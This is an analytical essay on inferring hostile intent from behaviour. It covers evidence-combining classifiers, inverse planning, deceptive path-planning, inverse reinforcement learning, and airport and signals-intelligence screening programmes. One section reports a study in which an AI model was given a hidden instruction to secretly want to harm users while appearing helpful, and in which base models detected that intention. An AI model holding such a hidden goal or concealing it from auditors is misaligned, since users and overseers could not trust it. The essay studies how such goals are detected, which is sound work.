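For aircraft A, half of the evidence does not distinguish between the answers, so it would be worth trying to get more. For aircraft B, all of the evidence supports one answer or the other, and it is almost evenly divided. An officer who saw only 0.55 could not tell which situation he was in. Being able to tell them apart helps a system that has to decide whether to wait, look again or call somebody.

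The advantage depends on how the masses are set. In Bhutia and colleagues' system, the unassigned mass for each classifier is its error rate in testing. A classifier that was right 81% of the time leaves 0.19 unassigned for every target, whether the target is a typical fighter or something absent from its training data. In the intent stage, the same method would leave 0.07 unassigned for a tree that recovers the rule 93% of the time. That 0.07 covers only doubt about whether the tree applied the rule correctly, and leaves out any doubt about whether the rule identifies hostile pilots.

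The range from 0.3 to 0.8 also does not limit the real probability of hostile intent. Bhutia and colleagues mention that their approach, unlike a Bayesian one, does not require prior probabilities. That is convenient when nobody knows the base rate, but the real probability still depends on it and can be far below 0.3 when attacks are rare.

Combining evidence can also make a system too certain. Dempster's rule, the standard method, multiplies the masses from two sources and assigns each product to whatever their answers have in common. It discards the products of contradictory answers and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If two sources both report the masses for aircraft A, the combined belief in "hostile" is 0.44 and the plausibility 0.73. The gap between belief and plausibility shrinks from 0.5 to 0.28, which is appropriate only if the sources are independent. One second of an aircraft's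 flight closely resembles the next, so combining them this way narrows the gap more than the evidence justifies.

Dempster's rule can give absurd results when classifiers strongly conflict. Suppose one classifier assigns 0.99 to "bomber" and 0.01 to "helicopter", and another assigns 0.99 to "airliner" and 0.01 to "helicopter". The rule gives "helicopter" a mass of 1 because it is the only answer they share, even though each classifier gave it only 0.01. Bhutia and colleagues change the rule so that conflicting mass goes to groups such as "bomber or airliner". This reduced the number of one-second samples in which their system misidentified a bomber from 475 to 251, but the masses still contain no information about what the bomber's crew intends.

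### Why pedestrians are easier to check

Whether a pedestrian crosses the road can become clear within four seconds of a prediction, and the camera that supplied the evidence also records the outcome. Six hours of recording in Toronto captured more than 500 crossings in front of one car. Researchers can therefore count mistakes, measure likelihood ratios, and repeat the test in another city. Air attacks, by contrast, are rare, and a warning or a missile may prevent anyone from finding out what the pilot would have done. A driver who slows down or speeds up can also change whether a pedestrian crosses, but researchers can usually still see what happens.

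Pedestrians also have little reason to mislead a driver, since most want the car to stop or at least avoid hitting them. A pilot planning an attack, however, has good reason to fly as an airliner would.

These advantages apply only to predicting whether a pedestrian will cross. Onlookers thought 898 people in Toronto meant to cross who then did not, and what those people wanted is unknown, as is the purpose of an aircraft that approaches and turns away. But the JAAD videos showed who had crossed, so Vinkestijn and You could discover that a model with an AUC of 0.87 on one set of streets was no better than guessing on another. Bhutia and colleagues could not have discovered a similar failure in predicting hostile intent by generating more tracks, because the same rule would have labelled those tracks.

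## Working backwards from actions to goals

A classifier can learn to recognise attackers only if somebody has already labelled examples of them. Inverse planning avoids this requirement by starting with an assumption about how people choose their actions, then inferring which goal would make the observed actions a sensible choice.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or posted a letter and hurried on to her next errand, or she may just be moving erratically. They compare such explanations with Bayes' rule:

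P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". An observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal on a list, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. P(goal) is the probability of the goal before anyone has moved. P(actions | goal) is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. This second probability depends on the surroundings, because a detour is weaker evidence of the person's goal if there is a wall in the way.

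Baker and colleagues calculate P(actions | goal) from a model of planning, so they do not need labelled examples. Each step costs the agent something until it reaches its goal, which makes the shortest route the best plan. The agent does not follow that plan perfectly, but it chooses better actions more often than worse ones:

P(action | goal) ∝ e^(β × value)

An action's value is minus the cost the agent can expect from taking it, and e is about 2.718. The number β sets how reliably the agent follows the best route. If β is 0, the agent moves at random, and if β is large, it almost never leaves that route.

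### The maze experiments

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a film of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible destinations, marked A, B and C. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the letters. The film paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each letter was to be the alien's goal. In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which route the same alien would take from a new starting point.

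The researchers then compared the average ratings with the predictions of four models. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| What the model assumes | Judging during the path | Judging an earlier point | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The agent may have a stop to make first | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
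| The goal is whatever the latest step points towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The crude rule in the last row did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because a dot on the shortest route to a letter is usually moving towards it. It failed when the latest steps were ambiguous but the earlier ones were not. Passing up an available route, for example, can be evidence about the goal. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a short cut to B. When the dot went round the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien bound for B should have used the gap.

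These correlations measure how closely the model agrees with people, not whether its inferences are correct. The researchers had drawn some of the paths round the wall as routes to B. On these paths, people and the best model both favoured A at first, then switched to B when the dot turned. The model explained the turn as a change of goal, although the researchers had intended B as the goal throughout. Because people and the model made the same mistake, it raised the correlation.

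The experiments also left out much of what makes intent hard to infer. The viewers knew that the dot had a goal and had a short list of possible goals. The model assumes that the agent has full knowledge of its surroundings, so it could not represent Anscombe's pump worker if he did not know about the poison. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) came closer to hostile intent by extending inverse planning to social goals, such as helping another agent up a hill or hindering it. Hindering someone is very different from wanting to kill them, but it does require a model of what the other agent wants.

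### A fork in a corridor

Suppose a corridor in a power station leads to a fork, with the control room to the left and the canteen to the right. Suppose also, for illustration, that one visitor in a hundred wants to sabotage the control room and the rest want lunch. Visitors with either goal must walk down the corridor, so every step along it is equally probable under both goals. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that a visitor in the corridor is a saboteur stays at 1% however closely the guards watch.

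At the fork, 90% of saboteurs turn left. So do 20% of the harmless visitors, who have misread the sign or want to look around. For a visitor who turns left:

P(hostile | left) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.207 ≈ 0.043

Turning left raises the probability that a person has hostile intent from 1% to about 4%, but 22 of every 23 people who turn left are harmless.

The result also depends on how reliably people are assumed to follow their plans. The model of changing goals fit the first maze experiment best with a β of 2. At that value, saboteurs would turn left 90% of the time if the turn saved them about 1.1 steps, and harmless visitors would do so 20% of the time if it wasted about 0.7 of a step. In the second experiment, the model fit best with a β of 0.5. With the same distances, 63% of saboteurs and 41% of harmless visitors would then turn left, and seeing the turn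 would raise the probability that someone is a saboteur only to 1.5%. Guards watching the same film of the turn would therefore reach different conclusions if they made different assumptions about how often people go the wrong way.

### What a deceiver gains by turning late

A saboteur who knows what the guards are watching for can turn right, as most harmless visitors do, and double back later. In the guards' model, 10% of saboteurs turn right, compared with 80% of harmless visitors, so her turn lowers their estimate of the probability that she is hostile from 1% to 0.13%.

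Her trick also weakens the evidence against other saboteurs. If half of those who would have turned left copied her, the probability that a saboteur turns left would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and a left turn would raise the probability that someone is a saboteur to only 2.2%.

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) describes a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places, while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. The convoy can hide its real destination by keeping to roads that lead to several places, or show a false one by heading for a decoy. Hiding may not lengthen the trip, because the shortest route to the real destination can also be the shortest route to another. The paper defines the "last deceptive point" as the last place on the route where the real destination is not yet the most probable one. A good deceptive route puts that point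 as near to the destination as possible.

Such deception has a limit. Their observer favours the destination towards which the traveller has made the most progress since the start. Suppose that the control room and the canteen are equally far from the entrance and 40 metres apart. Whatever route she takes, a saboteur can get no closer than 20 metres to the control room before it becomes the more probable destination. At a fast walk of 2 metres per second, she would reach it ten seconds later, which is all the time the guards would have to act. This assumes that the guards initially thought both destinations equally likely. If they think that few visitors are bound for the control room, she can get closer before it becomes the more probable destination.

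If guards allow for deception, a right turn no longer reassures them. KGB officers had the same problem when headquarters warned them that NATO might attack under the guise of training. Each side can also learn from the other. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers repeated journeys past an observer who learns.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

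An electrician and a saboteur who are both going to the control room have the same best route. Their goals are not identifiable from that route, meaning that even unlimited observations of it could not tell the goals apart.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to recover an agent's reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action according to how much the agent values it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which a given behavior is optimal. The set is large and includes useless ones. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every behavior is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, since someone who values nothing has no reason to act differently.

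Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the agent's preferences in the same order. To choose among the remaining reward functions, Ng and Russell looked for the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a reasonable way to get a single answer, but the behaviour does not show that the answer is true.

Observing the same agent in varied situations can narrow down its possible goals. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) confirms that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. It also proves that an observer can recover the reward if the agent chooses somewhat randomly, much like the agents in the mazes, and pursues the same reward in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience about future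 rewards. The randomness helps because how often the agent makes a bad choice shows how much worse it considers that choice.

Baker and colleagues' third experiment used the same principle. A single detour could be an accident, and an observer can explain any path by inventing a new purpose for each deviation. But when the alien started from several places and always passed through the same square, people concluded that it wanted to visit that square. The guards could likewise move the canteen to the other branch and see who still goes to the control room. That would distinguish saboteurs from people going to lunch, but not from electricians with work to do in the control room.

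### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that more observation may not remove. They separate what a person wants from the person's "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and mistake. Observers see only the actions, and for any set of wants, some planner would produce exactly those actions.

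A man who breaks a control panel may be a competent saboteur. He may also be a technician who wants the panel to work but always chooses the action that is worst for that purpose. If the technician makes this mistake with all his goals, the two men will behave identically in every situation, so watching them elsewhere will not help tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not rule out the technician, absurd as he sounds. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Turning the saboteur into the technician adds little more than two minus signs to the program, one to reverse what he wants and another to reverse how he plans. An even emptier explanation, that the man values doing exactly what he does, is among the simplest.

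They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than these, because it has to describe real human errors in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of that effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and all the results about simplicity depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language for writing the explanations.

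People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. One such assumption is that people mostly do things that help them get what they want. This rules out the perverse technician, so guards at a power station do not need to worry about him.

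Shared assumptions about how people behave are much less help in ordinary cases, where a hostile goal and a mistake are both plausible. A driver who keeps going after a warning shot may want to attack the checkpoint, or he may want to get home and have misunderstood the shot. If soldiers had watched him at ten other checkpoints, they might know how he usually responds to warnings, but they typically see him once. The observer and the driver can also have different assumptions if they come from different places. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour.

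### Friendly and hostile movements across cultures

A 2026 experiment compared how a computer program and people from Japan, Taiwan and China judged the same movements. According to Tohoku University's *Friend or Foe?*, researchers recorded the body movements of 80 performers from Japan and Taiwan in 160 clips. The performers had to show friendly or hostile intentions to an imaginary alien who knew no human language or culture. Some bowed or opened their arms, while others pretended to throw things. The 77 human observers watched all the clips and judged each one friendly or hostile.

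Japanese, Taiwanese and Chinese observers all easily recognised the Taiwanese performers' hostile movements, which were large and forceful. The Japanese performers' hostile movements had about a tenth of the motion energy. Japanese observers judged these correctly 76% of the time, Taiwanese observers 69% and Chinese observers 65%. Knowing how people around them usually express hostility evidently helped the Japanese observers, though the other two groups still did better than guessing.

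The program, a neural network that analyses how the joints of a body move over time, was right 69% of the time. People were probably more accurate overall, because they scored in the same range on the subtle Japanese clips alone, while the program's score appears to include easier clips. The program differed from people more in which clips were hard for it. The three groups of people made judgements that correlated with each other at over 0.79, but with the program's at only 0.26. For example, a person may judge someone standing still with arms tightly crossed to be hostile, while the program may classify the same clip as harmless because it detects almost no motion.

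Tohoku University attributes the difference to inverse planning, which people use and the program does not. That is plausible, but a low correlation shows only that the program judged differently from the people, not how the people reached their judgements.

The accuracy figures measure how often people's judgements matched the instruction each performer had received. The performers were trying to make their intentions plain to an alien, so the figures show how well people recognise hostility that is deliberately displayed, whereas a person planning an attack usually wants to hide their intentions.

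### What cyber attackers seem to prefer

Attackers on computer networks try to hide, but their actions leave records. In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) used the logs of six attacks that specialists staged for DARPA, the American military research agency. The logs recorded events such as a program starting or writing to a file. They linked the events by cause and searched for patterns that matched eight kinds of action, including downloading a tool and deleting evidence. In the largest case, this reduced 469,094 linked events to 17 actions by the attacker.

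Inverse reinforcement learning then assigned weights to six preferences: impact, sophistication, evasion, long duration, actions that make an attack easier to discover, and actions that make it easier to trace to its source. Since the attackers' true preferences were unavailable, Shinde and Doshi ran two learning methods and checked whether they ranked the six preferences alike. The rank correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, which is good agreement, although with only six items the lowest figure could be due to chance. Both methods also received the same actions and the same six preferences, so they could agree and both be wrong.

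Shinde and Doshi also compared the learned preferences with a "ground truth" that they took from the story of each attack. For instance, if the attacker had gained greater control of the computer, the ground truth included a preference for impact. The comparison therefore tests whether the method can recover a summary of the actions it was given, not whether it can identify what the attackers wanted.

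The results show how easily a preference can be confused with a side effect or a failure. In all six attacks, the strongest inferred preferences included being easy to discover and easy to trace. The attackers presumably wanted neither. Downloading tools and contacting their own servers left traces, much as Anscombe's man cast a shadow while pumping. In another case, the method gave negative weights to impact and evasion because the attacker left without gaining greater control or deleting the downloaded file. Shinde and Doshi call this a "failure to elevate privileges". An attacker who wanted greater control and could not get it would leave the same log as one who did not care about it.

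The weights may still be useful as a description of habits, which could help investigators link an attack to a known group. This would require a group's habits to stay much the same from one attack to the next, which the six logs do not establish. Investigators also cannot use the method to determine whether somebody is hostile, because it starts with files and connections they already know to be malicious.

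### Hidden instructions in a language model

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, October 2026) studies hidden intentions that are known exactly because the researcher wrote them. Amram gave an AI assistant a hidden instruction saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user, but that the situation offered no opportunity, so it should be helpful, harmless and honest. The assistant then gave short answers to 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram removed answers that contained revealing words or that an AI judge could tell apart from ordinary helpful ones.

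A base model (a language model trained only to continue text) then calculated how probable each remaining answer would be after a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and after a neutral description. The first probability divided by the second is a likelihood ratio, and Amram in effect multiplied the ratios from 30 answers together.

With 30 answers, the method distinguished the secretly harmful assistant from one without the instruction with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing. When Amram asked AI models which assistant had written each answer, they did no better than guessing. GPT-4.1 had an AUC of 0.48, and the model that had written the answers had 0.36. A harder test was to distinguish the desire to harm the user from a secret desire to become the user's closest friend. The base model scored 0.88 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.64. With six possible instructions to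 choose from, the base model picked the right one 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

The comparison with the secret friend is better evidence that the method can tell one intention from another, because both assistants had a secret and almost the same instruction. Amram also tried a description that mentioned only "a hidden intention". It separated the secretly harmful assistant from the ordinary one just as well, but it also picked out an assistant told to love owls, which had nothing to hide. The vague description was mostly detecting that the assistant had received some instruction.

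Even correctly identifying the assistant's instruction would not have predicted harm, because when Amram gave the secretly harmful assistant opportunities to do damage, the AI judge rated its answers harmful no more often than the ordinary assistant's. The method had identified what the instruction said, but the assistant was also following the part that told it to be harmless. The tests used small models and a list of candidate instructions, whereas a real auditor might have to find an intention that came from training and that nobody had thought to list.

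Amram also found that the scores overstated the evidence, so an auditor could not read them directly as probabilities. The remedy was to run the assistant many times under each candidate instruction and see what scores resulted. This remedy is not available for a pilot or a driver, because nobody can give a person a hostile intention, then a harmless one, and record how they behave with each.

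## Screening airport passengers for hostile intent

Airport security officers mostly look for weapons, which they can find with an X-ray machine or a pat-down. In 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began posting other officers at checkpoints across the country to watch passengers' behaviour. It called the programme Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) quotes a TSA plan under which this work "must be dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm".

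### How officers scored a passenger

The officers worked in pairs. One moved along the queue and chatted with passengers while the other watched how people reacted. They first judged what was normal for that place and time, then gave points to anyone who deviated from it. TSA estimated that an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger.

The Intercept (2015) published a leaked copy of the checklist, which TSA would not confirm. *Leaked US security documents reveal how to spot a terrorist* (Withnall, 2015) describes the scoring. A sign of stress, such as an exaggerated yawn, earned one point, a sign of fear, such as a cold stare, earned two, and a sign of deception, such as seeming to be in disguise, earned three. Passengers with up to three points went on as normal. Four or five points led to a referral, and at six the officers also notified the police.

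A referral took about 13 minutes. The officers searched the passenger and their bags, checked their documents and made casual conversation while looking for more signs. If the score rose far enough, or they found something like a forged passport, they called a police officer, who could question, release or arrest the passenger.

A passenger who has run to catch a flight may be late, panting, flushed and sweating. These signs score four points, which is enough for a referral. All four have the same cause, so adding them up counts the same evidence four times. TSA's assurance that no single behaviour would lead to a referral does not help this passenger, because she shows four.

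A former manager of these officers told The Intercept that virtually every passenger would show several of the signs. But in a government study, officers recorded signs in only about 8% of randomly chosen passengers. Either the manager exaggerated, or officers overlooked many signs in people they had no reason to suspect.

### Smugglers as stand-ins for attackers

That study was the main evidence for SPOT. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, commissioned it from the non-profit American Institutes for Research and published it in April 2011. The *SPOT Referral Report Validation Study Final Report Volume II* defines "high-risk" travellers as people "knowingly and intentionally attempting to defeat the airport security process". The researchers had no record of anyone's intentions, so they used arrests and forbidden items as proxies.

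From December 2009 to October 2010, officers at 43 airports screened 71,589 passengers chosen at random and 23,265 chosen through SPOT. The department gave the rates for the random group in its testimony in *Behavioral Science and Security* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2012).

| Proxy outcome | Rate in the random group | Implied number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 1 in 10,000 | About 7 |
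| False documents | 1 in 2,000 | About 36 |
| Serious prohibited or illegal items, including false documents | 1 in 750 | About 95 |
| Any of these | 1 in 750 | About 95 |

Larry Willis, who managed the research for the department, testified that SPOT was nine times as likely as random screening to identify a high-risk traveller. The advantage ranged from 4 to 52 times, depending on the outcome measured. But random screening identified only about 1 in 750 people as high-risk, so SPOT's rate was about 1 in 83, and some 99% of the people it selected had none of these outcomes. Any comparison of arrests also depended on about seven people arrested in the random group.

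GAO found that the comparison between SPOT referrals and randomly chosen passengers was biased in SPOT's favour. Officers knew which passengers they had chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. These passengers also started with few or no points, so they were less likely to reach the score at which officers called the police, and no one could be arrested unless the police were called. At one airport, the selection was not truly random because officers picked passengers by calling out whatever number came to mind.

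The reasons for arrest differed too. In the random group, everyone the police arrested had false documents or illegal items. Most of the arrests in the SPOT group were for other reasons, including outstanding warrants, disorderly conduct and public intoxication, the last of which officers can notice without a theory of hostile intent.

A fairer trial would still have used smugglers and people with forged papers as substitutes for attackers. All three groups may fear discovery, but success in finding the first two does not establish success in finding attackers. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, had raised this objection to such studies in 2008. Peter DiDomenica, the police officer who developed the original programme, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that about 1 passenger in 173 million was a known terrorist suspect. If SPOT's ninefold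 advantage also applied to these suspects, about 1 referral in 19 million would involve one.

DiDomenica still supported the programme. He said he had designed it mainly to keep dangerous people away from aircraft when intelligence and weapons searches had failed, and that Congress should not expect it to catch every terrorist. This is a reasonable defence of a brief extra search, which does much less harm than a missile fired at an airliner. But the defence requires evidence that officers select attackers more often than random selection would.

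### The auditors' findings

By 2013 TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT and had some 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports. GAO examined four reviews covering more than 400 studies of lie detection. People who judged by behaviour were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the reviews found that training in fields such as law enforcement made no difference. Fidgeting and avoiding eye contact were only weakly linked to lying. In experiments, people tended to move less when they lied, although many observers expect them to move more.

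The officers also differed greatly in how often they referred people. Among 2,199 officers at 49 airports, the rate over two years ranged from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 officers were not involved in any referral. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than anything else GAO tested. TSA replied that passengers differ between airports, which may partly explain the variation, but it could not supply the data to check this. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently.

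Officers at the 49 airports made about 61,000 referrals in those two years. They passed 8,700 of these to the police, who made 365 arrests. John Pistole, then head of TSA, told Congress that none of SPOT's arrests had been on terrorism charges, according to Government Executive's *How TSA Decides if You Might Be Acting Like a Terrorist* (2015). He argued that the programme deterred attackers. It may have, but there would also have been no terrorism arrests if there had been no attackers to deter.

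SPOT also missed nearly all the passengers who met its own proxy criteria. GAO's figures imply that roughly 880 million passengers used those airports in the two years. If 1 in 750 had a forbidden item or false papers, that is about 1.2 million people. Even if every passenger the officers referred had been one of them, the officers would have found only about 5% of the total.

GAO reanalysed the study's data on 41 signs and found that 20 of them were more common among passengers with none of the high-risk outcomes than among those with at least one. This is weaker evidence against the signs than it looks, because the database contained only passengers whom officers had referred. Someone without a particular sign could be included only by showing enough others, which may have been better predictors. A sign could therefore look misleading among referred passengers even if it was slightly useful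 among all passengers. The same problem affects the 14 signs that the original study found to be good predictors. GAO itself considered the data too unreliable for this kind of analysis.

A small study of a similar programme in another country suggests that the officers may have been responding more to passengers' physical attributes than to their behaviour. Security officials in that study wanted to question passengers chosen for their behaviour more often than passengers chosen at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with people who had similar physical attributes. They concluded that the original difference came more from profiling than from observing behaviour.

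The Department of Homeland Security rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. It called GAO's statistics misleading and said the auditors had overlooked unpublished research. It also objected that the research GAO cited did not concern airports. This objection has some merit, since volunteers who lie in an experiment usually have little to lose. However, the research included high-stakes cases, such as a police interview with an accused murderer, and if it cannot be applied to airports, then it also cannot support SPOT. In a letter to Congress, TSA (2014) maintained that its methods rested on "sound scientific principles" and cited the 2011 study.

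The department also said that SPOT only picked out people who showed fear or stress and sent them for closer screening, without trying to identify liars or terrorists. This more modest claim had better support. In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, had found that the evidence for reading mental states from behaviour was strongest for simple emotions, weak for deception and "nonexistent" for terrorist intent. But under TSA's own plan, the officers' job was to find people who meant harm. If they could detect only fear, TSA still needed to show that frightened passengers were more likely to be attackers.

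TSA later cut its list to 36 signs and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 sources provided valid evidence, which supported eight of the signs. The other 28 signs might still be useful, but after ten years TSA could not show that they were. According to GAO's 2019 testimony, also titled *Aviation Security*, TSA abolished the separate post of behaviour detection officer in the 2017 fiscal year. In August 2017, according to HSToday, it began training its ordinary screeners to use the signs instead.

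### FAST and volunteers with a secret

The Department of Homeland Security also tried to replace officers' visual observation with sensors. Its Future Attribute Screening Technology project, or FAST, aimed to build a mobile checkpoint that would identify people with "malintent", which the department defined as "the intent or desire to cause harm". The sensors measured signs such as heart rate, breathing and eye movements from a distance. Staff would then conduct a second screening of anyone the system flagged.

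Sensors could have solved one of SPOT's problems, the inconsistency between officers, because two sensors' heart rate readings should match more often than two officers' judgments of a cold stare. But sensors could not establish why a passenger's heart was beating fast. The passenger may be afraid of flying, late, ill or on the way to a funeral.

To test the system, researchers told some volunteers to play people with malintent. *Nature* reported in 2011 that the department put FAST's accuracy in the laboratory at about 70%. If this meant that it flagged 70% of the role players and 30% of everyone else, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.3, far too low to pick out a rare attacker, even if role players reacted exactly as attackers do.

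There are good reasons to doubt that volunteers playing attackers react as real attackers would. A role player knows that nobody will be hurt and that the worst outcome is failing a test. A real attacker has chosen the plan, may have rehearsed it and may be calm. Researchers in such an experiment classify volunteers by the instructions they received, and the sensors may detect only the strain of having a secret task. Amram's vague description of "a hidden intention" also fails to separate hostile intent from other secrets. Researchers could check for this problem by giving the other volunteers a harmless secret, such as a surprise present to smuggle past the guards. If the system flagged both groups equally often, it would be detecting secrecy rather than hostile intent.

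The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology listed a related project meant to detect hostile intent automatically from "culturally neutral" signs. In the Tohoku experiment, Japanese observers recognised Japanese performers' hostile movements better than other observers did, which suggests that such signs may be hard to find.

### Raised arms at Willesden Green

Transport for London, which runs the London Underground, tested software on the security cameras at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023. *WIRED* obtained documents about the trial and described them in February 2024. The software used 11 algorithms to look for events ranging from people on the tracks to fare evasion and aggression. It produced more than 44,000 alerts and sent 19,000 of them to station staff as events happened. These totals do not show how many alerts were correct.

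The developers had too few examples of aggression to train a program to recognise it, so they used raised arms as a substitute. People raise their arms in fights, but also to wave to a friend or to surrender. The software could therefore correctly detect raised arms when there was no aggression. It also flagged children who followed their parents through the ticket gates as possible fare dodgers. A sharper picture would not have corrected that mistake, because the children had in fact gone through behind someone else.

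### What the EU AI Act restricts

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers some of these systems. It defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces, voices or heartbeats. A system like FAST would therefore count as emotion recognition, even if its makers said it detected malintent rather than fear. Detecting an obvious gesture does not count unless somebody uses the gesture to infer an emotion.

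Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It has also banned using AI to predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. The word "solely" narrows this second ban considerably, and the police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

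Neither provision bans emotion recognition on airline passengers in general. The Act also permits lie detectors at borders where other law allows them, but classes them as high-risk, along with most other emotion recognition. Makers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The postponement would not affect the two bans, which remain in force.

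Requiring makers to state a system's accuracy will help only if regulators also ask what the test labels represent. For example, the maker of a border lie detector could truthfully report 70% accuracy after testing it on volunteers whom a researcher had told to lie.

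## Scoring people as suspected militants from surveillance data

Unlike TSA officers, intelligence agencies can score people they have never seen, using records of where a phone goes and how its owner uses it. Analysts call the routine shown in these records a "pattern of life". The US National Security Agency (NSA) built a system called SKYNET to find phones whose movements and use resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers' phones. Israeli intelligence officers have described another system, Lavender, that rates people in Gaza as possible militants. Both systems look for a resemblance to known members of an armed group, so a person can score highly without showing any sign of planning an attack.

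### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The CIA found Osama bin Laden by tracking an al-Qaeda courier through calling patterns, so the NSA had good reason to look for more couriers. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), slides that Edward Snowden leaked, describes that search. The agency started with seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards that it linked to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It then searched about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) that it had seen in Pakistan and in no other country except possibly Afghanistan.

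For each selector, the NSA calculated 80 features, including the average number of incoming calls per day. It also counted the different phone cells each selector had used, and found that couriers travelled more than most people. A second set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists other signs that interested the agency, such as round trips from Peshawar to Lahore, overnight stays, frequent changes of SIM card and phones that only received calls. Each has innocent explanations. For example, someone who only receives calls may be a careful courier or may have run out of credit.

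The NSA's first classifier averaged the known couriers' features and flagged selectors close to that average. When the agency set it to find half of the couriers, it also flagged at least 20% of everyone else. A random forest, which trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their votes, did much better. The NSA left out one courier pair at a time, trained the forest on the others and a random set of Pakistani selectors, and tested whether it could find the omitted pair. The agency assumed that all the random selectors were innocent, which was reasonable because couriers are rare.

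To get more training examples, analysts searched the agency's reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell again, although by another measure the missing couriers ranked slightly lower than before.

| Training examples | False-alarm rate when missing half the couriers | False alarms per 100,000 selectors | False alarms in 55 million |
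|---|---|---|---|
| The known couriers | 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 |
| The known couriers and numbers from the reports | 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 |

The last column counts phones and SIM cards, so the number of people would be smaller if some people had several. Even so, the better version would mostly flag the wrong phones. If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, it would flag 50 of them along with 4,400 others, so about one flagged phone in 89 would belong to a courier.

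The miss rate is less certain than the false-alarm rate because it is based on only seven pairs, so missing half means missing three or four. If one courier used two of those pairs, the forest could also have been trained on one and tested on the other, which would have made the test too easy. Analysts had chosen the extra numbers partly for their travel patterns, so the forest learned which journeys analysts found interesting as well as what couriers do.

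When the NSA ranked all 55 million selectors, it found that it was already monitoring 21 of the top 500, compared with an average of 0.64 in a random 500. The agency concluded that it was "on the right track". The ranking was clearly better than chance at finding phones that had already attracted suspicion, but that is a weak test of whether it found couriers. The random average implies that the NSA was monitoring roughly 70,000 of these selectors, and surely not all of them belonged to couriers. According to The Intercept (2015), the known users near the top included members of Pakistan's spy agency and somebody described only as "Sikh Extremist".

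### The journalist who travelled like a courier

The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. On its slide, the NSA listed him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and noted that he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his taped messages for broadcast. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) warned that the United States was treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism.

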